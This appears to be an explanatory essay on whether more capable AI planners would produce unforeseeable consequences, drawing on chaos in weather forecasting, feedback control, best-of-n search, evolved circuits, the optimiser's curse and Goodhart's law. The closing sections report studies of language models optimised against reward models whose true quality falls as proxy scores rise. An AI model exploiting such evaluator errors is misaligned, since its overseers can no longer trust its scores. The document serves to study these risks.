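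So each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Someone who could place the ball to within a millimetre could predict about two bounces. Improving that precision ten-millionfold, to roughly the limit that physics allows, adds only ten more bounces.

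### A day per decade

The weather is a better test, because thousands of people have spent decades trying to predict it with ever larger computers. Heninger and Johnson observe that forecasts have improved at a roughly linear rate. They guess that exponentially more computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder, as the formula would suggest.

The US National Hurricane Center's official five-day forecasts of where a storm will go have improved by about 2% a year since 2001, according to *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published alongside the team's paper in Nature, reports a recent jump with AI. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, its strength and the extent of its winds were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The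 team equates the extra day with about a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

Outside researchers have confirmed much of the gain in predicting paths. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's type of model gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the leading European physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated. But this jump has not yet led to a faster rate of improvement. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that DeepMind's next model improved path and strength forecasts consistently but by relatively little.

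An extra day of warning is very valuable to people who have to evacuate a coast. In 2025 the model helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica. But the gain is still only one day, and it seems to have come mostly from a better model, since the atmospheric measurements were much the same as before.

Measurement may also run into a harder limit than the logarithm. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, but errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the small eddies around it faster still. A finer model adds smaller features, whose errors grow sooner. Suppose a model is good for seven days, and each halving of its grid adds half as much time as the last improvement did.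 The horizon is then

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

even with an infinitely fine grid. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to fit its forecasts to the weather that followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86%. A smaller set of forecasts, adjusted over a longer period, remained useful for 27.5 days. However, the method needs the later weather to find the right starting data, and nobody knows how to find it in advance. The same starting data also reduced a different model's errors much less, so some of the adjustments were making up for GraphCast's own faults. The result is evidence that better starting data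 could improve forecasts a lot, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement a forecaster could ever achieve.

AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. The omission seems to make forecasts better, since a model can learn the average effect of small features without copying their errors. A version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version that steps forward an hour at a time behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

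So the limit for large weather patterns might be two weeks or a month. Either would modestly extend the ten days or so that forecasters manage now, and a superintelligence that reached it still couldn't predict the day of a storm a year ahead.

### Knowing the odds

People can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system much further ahead than its path. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next November, but we can look up how often it rains there in November.

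Weather agencies use this by running a forecast many times from slightly different starting points. DeepMind now produces 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. If 300 of them hit a city, the forecast gives that city a 30% chance. If the forecast is calibrated, nobody should be surprised when the storm arrives. Chaos therefore limits foresight but doesn't necessarily cause surprises. Aid agencies can act on the odds, as Palmer describes, by choosing a threshold probability in advance and sending food and shelter once the forecast exceeds it.

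Averaging extends the useful range of forecasts a little. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that averaging over wider areas and up to 16 days moved the horizon for large weather patterns from about 2–3 weeks to about 3–4 weeks. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model roughly matched the leading physics-based system and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six. By then a forecaster is estimating something like the chance of an unusually wet month, which is enough for a farmer choosing seed but doesn't help someone planning an event on a particular day.

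The statistics can also fail, and Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this happens. In a multistable system, the long-run pattern depends on the starting state. Earth's climate may be an example, since in some models the same sunlight can sustain either a mild planet or one covered in ice. In a non-stationary system, the pattern changes unpredictably, so past frequencies become a poor guide. An agent that relies on the old odds in either kind of system may be confidently wrong, and therefore surprised.

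More accurate forecasts are not necessarily better calibrated. *WeatherNext 3* reports that the new model's forecasts were more accurate than its predecessor's, but its scenarios for a storm's strength and extent tended to be too similar to one another, and this problem was worse than in the earlier model. A model that forecasts very well for ten days may also get the statistics wrong over a year. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons.

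### Steering instead of predicting

Many readers of Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted its mathematics but rejected its conclusion that an agent that can't predict what will happen can't plan to perform consistently well. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one reader points out that pinball experts do perform consistently well. Another says that they can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to go on. Heninger himself notes that they catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it, so it rarely gets into the part of the table where its path is chaotic.

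An agent that can act on a system need not predict what the system would do if left alone, because it can correct errors as they arise. Suppose it measures and adjusts the system every c days, bringing the error back to e₀ each time. Just before each adjustment the error is e₀ × 2^(c/d), which stays tolerable forever as long as c is shorter than the prediction horizon, so the agent only has to predict as far as its next correction. If a magnet under Heninger's table could put the ball back on course to within a millimetre after every bounce, the error would never grow much beyond 5 mm, and the ball could keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely.

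The long comment argues that speed, good prediction and strong intervention can partly replace one another. Experimental fusion reactors called tokamaks hold a very unstable plasma in place with controllers that are fast but not especially sophisticated. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any sensing if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. Sensitivity can also help the agent, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. The agent can also choose a plan that works whatever happens. For example, a government that stops subsidising insurance for beach houses will reduce hurricane damage without knowing where any hurricane will go.

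*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the pessimistic argument would also rule out things humans have already done, since they build cities and fly to the Moon despite living among chaotic systems. A superintelligence could do little better than humans only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and there is no good reason to believe that.

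I'd-be-a-god stories about a machine that plans a thousand steps ahead do not survive the arithmetic, but the reply doesn't need them.

### What steering requires

*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) proposes diverting storms with small, well-timed disturbances to the atmosphere. In two very simple models of the atmosphere, the disturbances needed were usually below 2% of the system's energy. In a simulation with the AI model Aurora, a disturbance applied days in advance shifted a hurricane's track away from a major city.

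But according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Aurora is one of the models in which tiny errors don't grow rapidly. The simulated storm may therefore have been easier to steer than a real one, whose small eddies would soon start to blur the effect of the push. The American government tried to weaken real hurricanes in Project Stormfury in the mid-twentieth century, but it ran few experiments and the results were inconclusive. Huang and colleagues accept that their method would need close monitoring and repeated correction.

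Steering something after its release depends on staying in contact with it. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles in the sugar cane. The toads bred and spread across the north of the country, and nobody could remove them. Anything that copies itself or travels out of reach is hard to steer after release, so whoever releases it has to predict much more of what it will do.

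Corrections also have to arrive before the error becomes intolerable. Tokamak operators still sometimes lose control of the plasma, which in a large machine can cause serious damage within a fraction of a second. Corrections must also be based on good measurements, which the software on the Boeing 737 MAX did not have.

Feedback controls only what the agent measures. Oil companies that put lead in petrol controlled engine knock very well, but nothing in that process responded to the lead in children's blood. Successful steering is therefore better evidence that a capable agent can reach its goals than that it will avoid accidents along the way. Plans meant to work whatever happens have the same weakness, since they cover only the possibilities the planner thought to include.

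Finally, the steps have to be reversible, or at least small enough that the agent can still correct a mistake. A hurricane pushed away from one city may hit another, and by then no adjustment will help. For such an action, the agent needs to foresee the result before it starts, and a thousandfold better measurement extends its forecast by only ten doubling times.

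## Does stronger search find more unprecedented actions?

How much an agent has to foresee depends on what it does, and a more capable agent usually has more possible actions to choose from. It chooses by searching, which means generating candidate actions, scoring each for how well it should work, and taking the one with the highest score. A search is stronger if it covers more candidates, scores them more accurately, or uses earlier scores to generate better candidates. The relocation view depends on stronger search finding actions whose results the agent can't reliably predict, not just improving on familiar ones.

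### The best of n

The simplest search draws n samples from what the agent would ordinarily do and keeps the best. Suppose an excellent option turns up once in 10,000 samples. If the agent acts on its first sample, it will almost never take that option. If it draws ten, the chance of finding the option is about 1 in 1,000, and if it draws 10,000, the chance is 63%.

Researchers measure how far a search departs from ordinary behaviour with a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each option the search picks, they ask how many times likelier the search made it, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the search might pick, weighted by how often it picks it. The unit is the nat. Zero nats means that the search changed nothing, and each extra nat multiplies the typical ratio by about 2.7. For the best of n samples:

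divergence ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all the options from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that an ordinary choice is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n choices has probability density n × u^(n−1) at rank u. An ordinary choice has density 1 everywhere, so this is also how many times more likely the search is to pick an option of that rank than an ordinary choice is. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among the options the search picks, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n.

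| Samples | Divergence | Typical pick becomes likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 370 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 nats | 37,000 |

Sampling is also limited, because drawing n samples can make an option at most n times as likely to come up. With 1,000 samples, an option that ordinarily comes up once in a trillion tries still comes up less than once in a billion.

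In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper limit and is accurate when the samples rarely repeat. Their counterexample has two equally likely options. A thousand samples will almost certainly include the better one, but this only doubles its probability, so the divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

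With enough samples, the search always picks the best option, and the divergence settles at ln(1/p), where p is how often the agent would have picked that option anyway. If p is 0.9, the divergence never exceeds about 0.1 nats. Stronger search therefore leads to unusual actions only where people rarely take the best actions.

Where the best actions are rare, though, the search almost never picks ordinary ones. The best of ten samples comes from the worse half of the options only once in 1,024 times. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a limit for the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over ordinary choices instead of the search's picks. That limit is n − 1 − ln n, or about 992 nats for 1,000 samples, and it is so large because the search makes most ordinary choices practically impossible.

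### Three kinds of novelty

Divergence measures only rarity. An action is rare under past practice if people could easily have chosen it but hardly ever did. An action can also be unprecedented because it is new to people, meaning nobody has thought of it before, or because it is untested, meaning its result depends on physical effects outside tested conditions.

Looking new is different from being untested. A freshly composed crossword is new to people, but nobody expects it to have surprising effects. A record-breaking bridge may follow a very familiar plan and still be untested at its scale. Only untested actions bear directly on unforeseeable consequences, so a list of machine inventions that merely look odd does little to support the relocation view.

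The most famous odd-looking choice by a machine is the 37th move in the second game of a Go match played in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won the match against the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. One part of the program, trained at first on expert human games, suggested moves, and another part estimated who would win. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have scored very highly to be chosen when a human was so unlikely to play it.

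Move 37 was rare in past human play, but it carried no unknown physical effects, because AlphaGo had the complete rules of Go and no move could affect anything outside the board. People can find rare moves too. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as improbable, and AlphaGo lost that game. So even with fixed rules, an unusual position can defeat a very strong player, though the only consequence is a lost game.

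### Urania

Physical design is a harder case because anything built is subject to all of physics, including the parts the designer left out. The largest published search of this kind concerns gravitational-wave detectors. The two American LIGO observatories each send laser beams down a pair of four-kilometre arms to detect changes in the arms' relative length smaller than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for better layouts of the lasers and mirrors.

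Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that one version of the design space contains about 10³⁰ layouts, of which people had explored perhaps ten basically different ones in sixty years. Urania explored thousands. That is still a negligible share of the total, so the search succeeded mostly by going in good directions rather than by covering more of the space.

Krenn and colleagues made this possible by describing every layout as one grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent is the same as removing it, so a series of small adjustments can turn one layout into a very different one. Urania began with thousands of starting designs, most of them random. It ran 1,000 improvements in parallel, usually starting from the better designs found so far, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5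 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. The designs improved in jumps, with long periods of little progress between them.

The search yielded 50 published designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned upgrade designed by human experts. The team first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so the new designs' remaining advantage came from their layout. Across four types of signal, the largest improvement in sensitivity over the tuned Voyager ranged from 2.2-fold to 5.3-fold. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that the best design could observe about 50 times as large a volume of space.

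Physicists found some of the designs baffling. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari's team spent months working out why one design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring. They concluded that it probably relied on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had devised decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* adds that the researchers recognised many of the techniques in the designs, but many others remained completely alien to them.

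The designs were new to people, but their performance was still foreseeable because Urania scored each one with a standard simulator based on known physics. A physicist who doesn't understand why a layout works can still predict its performance by running the same simulator. A strange design therefore does not necessarily have unknown consequences.

But the score left out some things, including thermal noise, the tiny jitter of warm mirror coatings. The team simplified some of the best designs, calculated this noise, and found it unacceptably high in those that bounced light between mirrors very close together. They raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam and so less noise, and optimised the designs again. They could do this before building anything because physicists already knew how to calculate thermal noise.

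Krenn and colleagues had the simulator check each design at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the search produced useless designs that were very sensitive at exactly the frequencies checked. This is an example of a search favouring options whose value the score overestimates.

Nobody had built any of the 50 designs when Caltech Experimental Gravity described the project. It listed ground vibration, and instabilities in which the light makes the mirrors vibrate, among the effects still missing from the score. Some designs shine very powerful light on mirrors weighing only ten grams. If such a detector behaved unexpectedly, that would be the kind of surprise the relocation view predicts, though probably more an expensive disappointment than a disaster.

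### Antennas and chips

Engineers have sent a strange design into space without any such trouble. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, by Lohn, Hornby and Linden, describes antennas for three small NASA satellites that launched on 22 March 2006. The shapes came from two evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter the best designs so far and keep the improvements. When NASA changed the mission's requirements during testing, the team evolved, built and tested new prototypes within a month. One of these designs became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The shape was new to people, but the team tested the antenna on the ground before the mission depended on it.

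Recent radio chips follow the same pattern. At Princeton, Kaushik Sengupta's group used deep learning to design wireless chips whose metal parts look random. Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (The Engineer, *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*). *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the system now works without human templates.

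USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a different method that uses no neural network or training data. It makes guided random changes and scores the results with physics. The Princeton work used one metal layer, but this method uses several of the about two dozen available in a modern chip, which helps make its chips smaller and better.

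Both methods find shapes that an engineer would almost never draw. But the equations for electric and magnetic fields are among the best tested in science, and they apply to irregular shapes as well as regular ones. On the available evidence, the chip designs are new to people but don't depend on untested physical effects.

### Circuits that used the room

The clearest examples of designs that depend on untested effects came from searches without a simulator. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, testing every candidate on a real chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. The circuit could use up to 100 cells and had no clock, although each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second and the tones were about 100,000 times slower. Many people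 thought such a circuit couldn't tell the tones apart.

A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possibilities. Thompson started with 50 random circuits, none of which showed any ability. In each generation he kept the best circuit and bred 49 more, mostly from high scorers, with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, or some 200,000 trials, the best circuit worked perfectly. Because each generation built on the last, the search found a circuit that independent random samples would almost certainly have missed.

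Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. The circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree temperature range it had evolved in. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

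Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports even odder results from an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, using ten transistors. Half of the twenty runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating properly because they had become radios, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. In related experiments, one group of circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, and some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

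The researchers could not fully explain the successful oscillators either. When they simulated these circuits with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the circuits did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

None of this broke a known law of physics. Engineers know that radio signals leak into circuits and normally design circuits to keep such effects small enough to ignore. Nothing in the evolutionary search required this. It produced circuits that operated in conditions where the usual simplified models had never been needed, and those models failed.

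However, these circuits only partly support the relocation view. An evolutionary algorithm tries things and keeps what works without predicting the results, so only the people watching were surprised. An agent that plans with a model of the world would not choose an action because of an effect missing from its model, though it might run into that effect when it acted. A more capable agent might also have included the soldering iron in its model. The experiments do show that a great deal of usable physics lies outside the models that competent engineers work with, even on a laboratory bench.

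### Reasons for expecting fewer surprises

Machine inventions often turn out to be less novel than they look. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jason Lohn, who worked on the NASA antennas, had seen several algorithms arrive at designs that other inventors had already patented. Quanta Magazine describes a more recent case in quantum physics, in which Krenn's group used software to find a new way of entangling particles of light that had never met. Entangled particles share a single quantum state. Krenn was at first convinced that the design was wrong, but it turned out to use ideas from another area of optics and was simpler than the standard 1993 method. A team in China built it in 2024, and it worked.

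That experiment is good evidence for the competence view, since the design bewildered experts but behaved exactly as the mathematics predicted. Recombining known methods is not always safe, because engineers can understand each part without understanding how the parts affect one another. This happened with Thompson's chip, which consisted entirely of ordinary cells. But if the theory covers the interactions as well as the parts, as it does for a few particles of light, an unusual combination need not surprise anyone.

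A search inside a simulator also cannot exploit effects that the simulator omits. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could hardly have invented their radio, because the programmer would have needed to decide beforehand which signals from the surroundings could affect the circuit. If the simulator is accurate, this restriction makes the results trustworthy. Krenn and colleagues say that methods like theirs can succeed on problems with a huge number of options, a clear goal and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator.

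Those conditions also make the successful cases unrepresentative. Optics and radio engineering have excellent simulators because people have tested the underlying physics for over a century. Nobody has a comparable simulator for an ecosystem or a national economy, but an agent could still search for plans there by using a worse model or experimenting on the real system.

Researchers are also tempted to replace good simulators with faster ones. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) use neural networks to imitate a slow physics simulator, so they can run it less often and search more designs. But a network is most reliable on designs like those it learned from, and a strong search tends to move away from them, so somebody has to check the best results with the full simulator.

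People may also get better at understanding what a search has found. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn says that working out a machine's solution often used to take days or weeks, if his group managed it at all. The group has trained a language model to write short Python programs that each generate a whole family of experiments. A physicist can read the program and see which structures repeat. This should make it easier to notice when a design relies on a doubtful assumption, though reading the program cannot reveal an effect missing from the theory.

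Developers can also make a search less likely to choose unusual actions. Beirami and colleagues describe a common way of training language models that subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to how far the model diverges from its ordinary behaviour. An unusual answer then has to be much better than an ordinary one to be chosen. Because the penalty depends only on rarity, it would discourage move 37, which could do no physical harm, but might easily allow a routine action on a scale that nobody has tried.

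## Does choosing the best-looking plan favour plans the model gets wrong?

A search picks the plan with the highest score, but each score is only an estimate of the plan's value. A plan with an inflated estimate is more likely to come first, so the winner tends to be worth less than its score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest introduces the bias.

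Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen plan falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With thirty plans the shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the plans weaken the curse, because a plan that is much better than the rest will usually be chosen on merit. But they weaken it less than Smith and Winkler first reported, because an error in their simulation made most of the shortfalls too small (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*). If the true values of the three plans are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time.

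### Familiar and untested plans

The curse is more relevant to unforeseeable consequences when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, an agent might have 50 familiar plans and 50 untested ones. In both groups, the true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar plans and 3 for the untested ones, because nobody has checked its model in the conditions those plans would create.

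The estimates vary more than the true values because they include the errors too. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41 for familiar plans and √(1 + 9) = 3.16 for untested ones. The highest of 50 normal draws is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best familiar plan therefore appears to be worth about 3.2, and the best untested plan about 7.1. To find what they are really worth on average, multiply each estimate by the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

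average true value = estimate × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

That share is a half for the familiar plans and a tenth for the untested ones.

| | Best-looking familiar plan | Best-looking untested plan |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Average true value | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of being worse than a typical plan | 2% | 23% |

An agent that takes its estimates at face value will nearly always choose an untested plan. It expects 7.1 and gets 0.7, when it could have had 1.6.

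A wider search increases the error. With 10,000 plans in each group, the best-looking untested plan appears to be worth 12.2 but is worth 1.2, while the best-looking familiar plan is worth 2.7. The agent does better than with the shorter list, but it overestimates its plan by 11 instead of 6.4, and it loses more by choosing an untested plan over a familiar one.

These disappointments aren't disasters, because the untested plans are as good on average as the familiar ones. Yudkowsky's essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives a worse example. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five actions lose $20 each, but the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of $100. On average, the best-looking of the losing actions appears to be worth about $96, so the agent will probably choose an action that loses money.

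### Discounting unreliable estimates

Defenders of the competence view have a good reply. An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can apply the formula above before it chooses. It halves the estimates for the familiar plans and cuts those for the untested plans to a tenth, which leaves 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.7 for the untested one. It then picks the familiar plan and, on average, gets what it expects. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction of this kind, which statisticians call shrinkage. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, found that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

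The repair works only if the agent knows roughly how unreliable its model is in untested conditions. In the example, the model's errors there have a standard deviation of 3, but the agent will usually choose the familiar plan as long as it believes the figure is above about 1.9. If it assumes its model works as well in untested conditions as in familiar ones, it halves its estimates for both plans, expects 3.6 from the untested plan, and chooses that one.

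The agent also can't learn the right discount from its estimates alone. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains, the guarantee also fails if the agent is wrong about how much the true values vary. The untested estimates have a standard deviation of 3.16. True differences of 1 and errors of 3, as in the example, would produce this spread, but so would true differences of 3 and errors of 1. In the second case, the untested plans would be a real opportunity, and the agent should discount the estimate of 7.1 only to 6.4. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to compare some estimates with outcomes, and it has no outcomes for untested conditions. It could look at how badly its models did the last few times it entered new conditions, which helps if the next conditions are unfamiliar in a similar way.

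People who rank charities face the same difficulty. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal explains that a donor who funds the charity with the highest estimated impact should expect that estimate to be too high. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked for an explicit way to adjust its models for this bias but found nothing promising, so it kept gathering evidence and questioning its assumptions.

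Yudkowsky adds that a wide search will also find any flaws in the discounts. Suppose the agent correctly judges the size of the error in its estimates for all but one in a thousand untested plans. For those, the error has a standard deviation of 30, but the agent thinks it is 3. A list of 50 untested plans has a 5% chance of including such a plan. A list of 10,000 includes about ten, and the best-looking of them appears to be worth 46. The agent discounts this to 4.6, which usually still beats the best familiar plan at 2.7, so it usually chooses the misjudged plan. On average, that plan is really worth 0.05.

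### When the old relation breaks

The optimiser's curse belongs to a larger family of problems known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens:

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high measure also chooses noise. The optimiser's curse is of this kind.
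- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but choosing extreme values leads to cases where the relation is different.
- **Causal:** acting on the measure changes its connection with the goal, as when a row of windmills slows the wind that its builders had measured.
- **Adversarial:** someone else exploits the measure, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

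The extremal kind is the most relevant to untested conditions. Height predicts basketball ability fairly well, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A scout with data on thousands of ordinary players could estimate the noise in the relation very accurately and still not know that it reverses at extreme heights.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal kind further. Sometimes the model leaves out a term that is small in ordinary cases and large in extreme ones, as the bridge designers' formulas left out the movement of the deck in the wind. In other cases the model is correct for everything observed so far, but a different process takes over beyond some boundary. For instance, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More data from the ordinary range may reveal a small missing term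 but is much less likely to reveal a new process.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian discounting deals with it. The paper compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and says this kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply. A Bayesian agent could in principle allow for such changes, but only if it gave them a reasonable probability before seeing any.

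The harm a search does also depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that normally distributed errors give only a weak form of the law, in which a higher score still means a better plan on average. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, this relation reverses among the highest scores, where a higher score means a worse plan on average. Roughly the same reversal occurs among the plans with rare huge errors, where an untested plan that scores 8 is worth about 0.8 on average, but one that scores 46 is worth about 0.05 because its score is almost certainly due to a huge error.

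*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal, and finds that this doesn't change the nature of the effect if very large errors and very large goal values are both rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI is a candidate for the strong form of Goodhart's law, because training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly. That seems right, but we can't infer from a gap between the system and its objective how common huge errors are.

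### Reward models

AI developers have measured these effects in language models. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers with high scores, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

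Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

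They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language model's original behaviour. The gain in gold score fitted these formulas:

keeping the best of n answers: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. With the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the divergence, losing the whole gain takes four times as much divergence as reaching the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

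Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The improvement was smooth and roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size helped by about the same amount. More training data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model being trained made little difference to where the peak came, although the experiments covered only two sizes.

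Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors could never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then favour answers that are far too long. Their experiments left out any error from differences between the gold model and the human judgement it imitated.

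The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

### Later results

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared language-model judges that gave an immediate verdict on two stories with judges that reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when both kinds were used to train a language model to write stories, the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons, according to the same gold judge. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was a better trainer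 than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Accuracy in tested conditions was therefore a poor guide to which judge would remain reliable once the search moved beyond those conditions.

Larger judges again helped, even when they were larger than the writer, but with reasoning judges, larger writers peaked sooner. The largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, peaked at around step 130 of training, while the two smallest were still near their best at around step 460. This differs from the 2022 result and fits the relocation view better, because the more capable writer seems to have reached the judge's mistakes earlier. Raychev and colleagues did not establish that as the cause.

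The gold judge also had weaknesses. In one of the winning setups, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A different judge preferred the winning method's output in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

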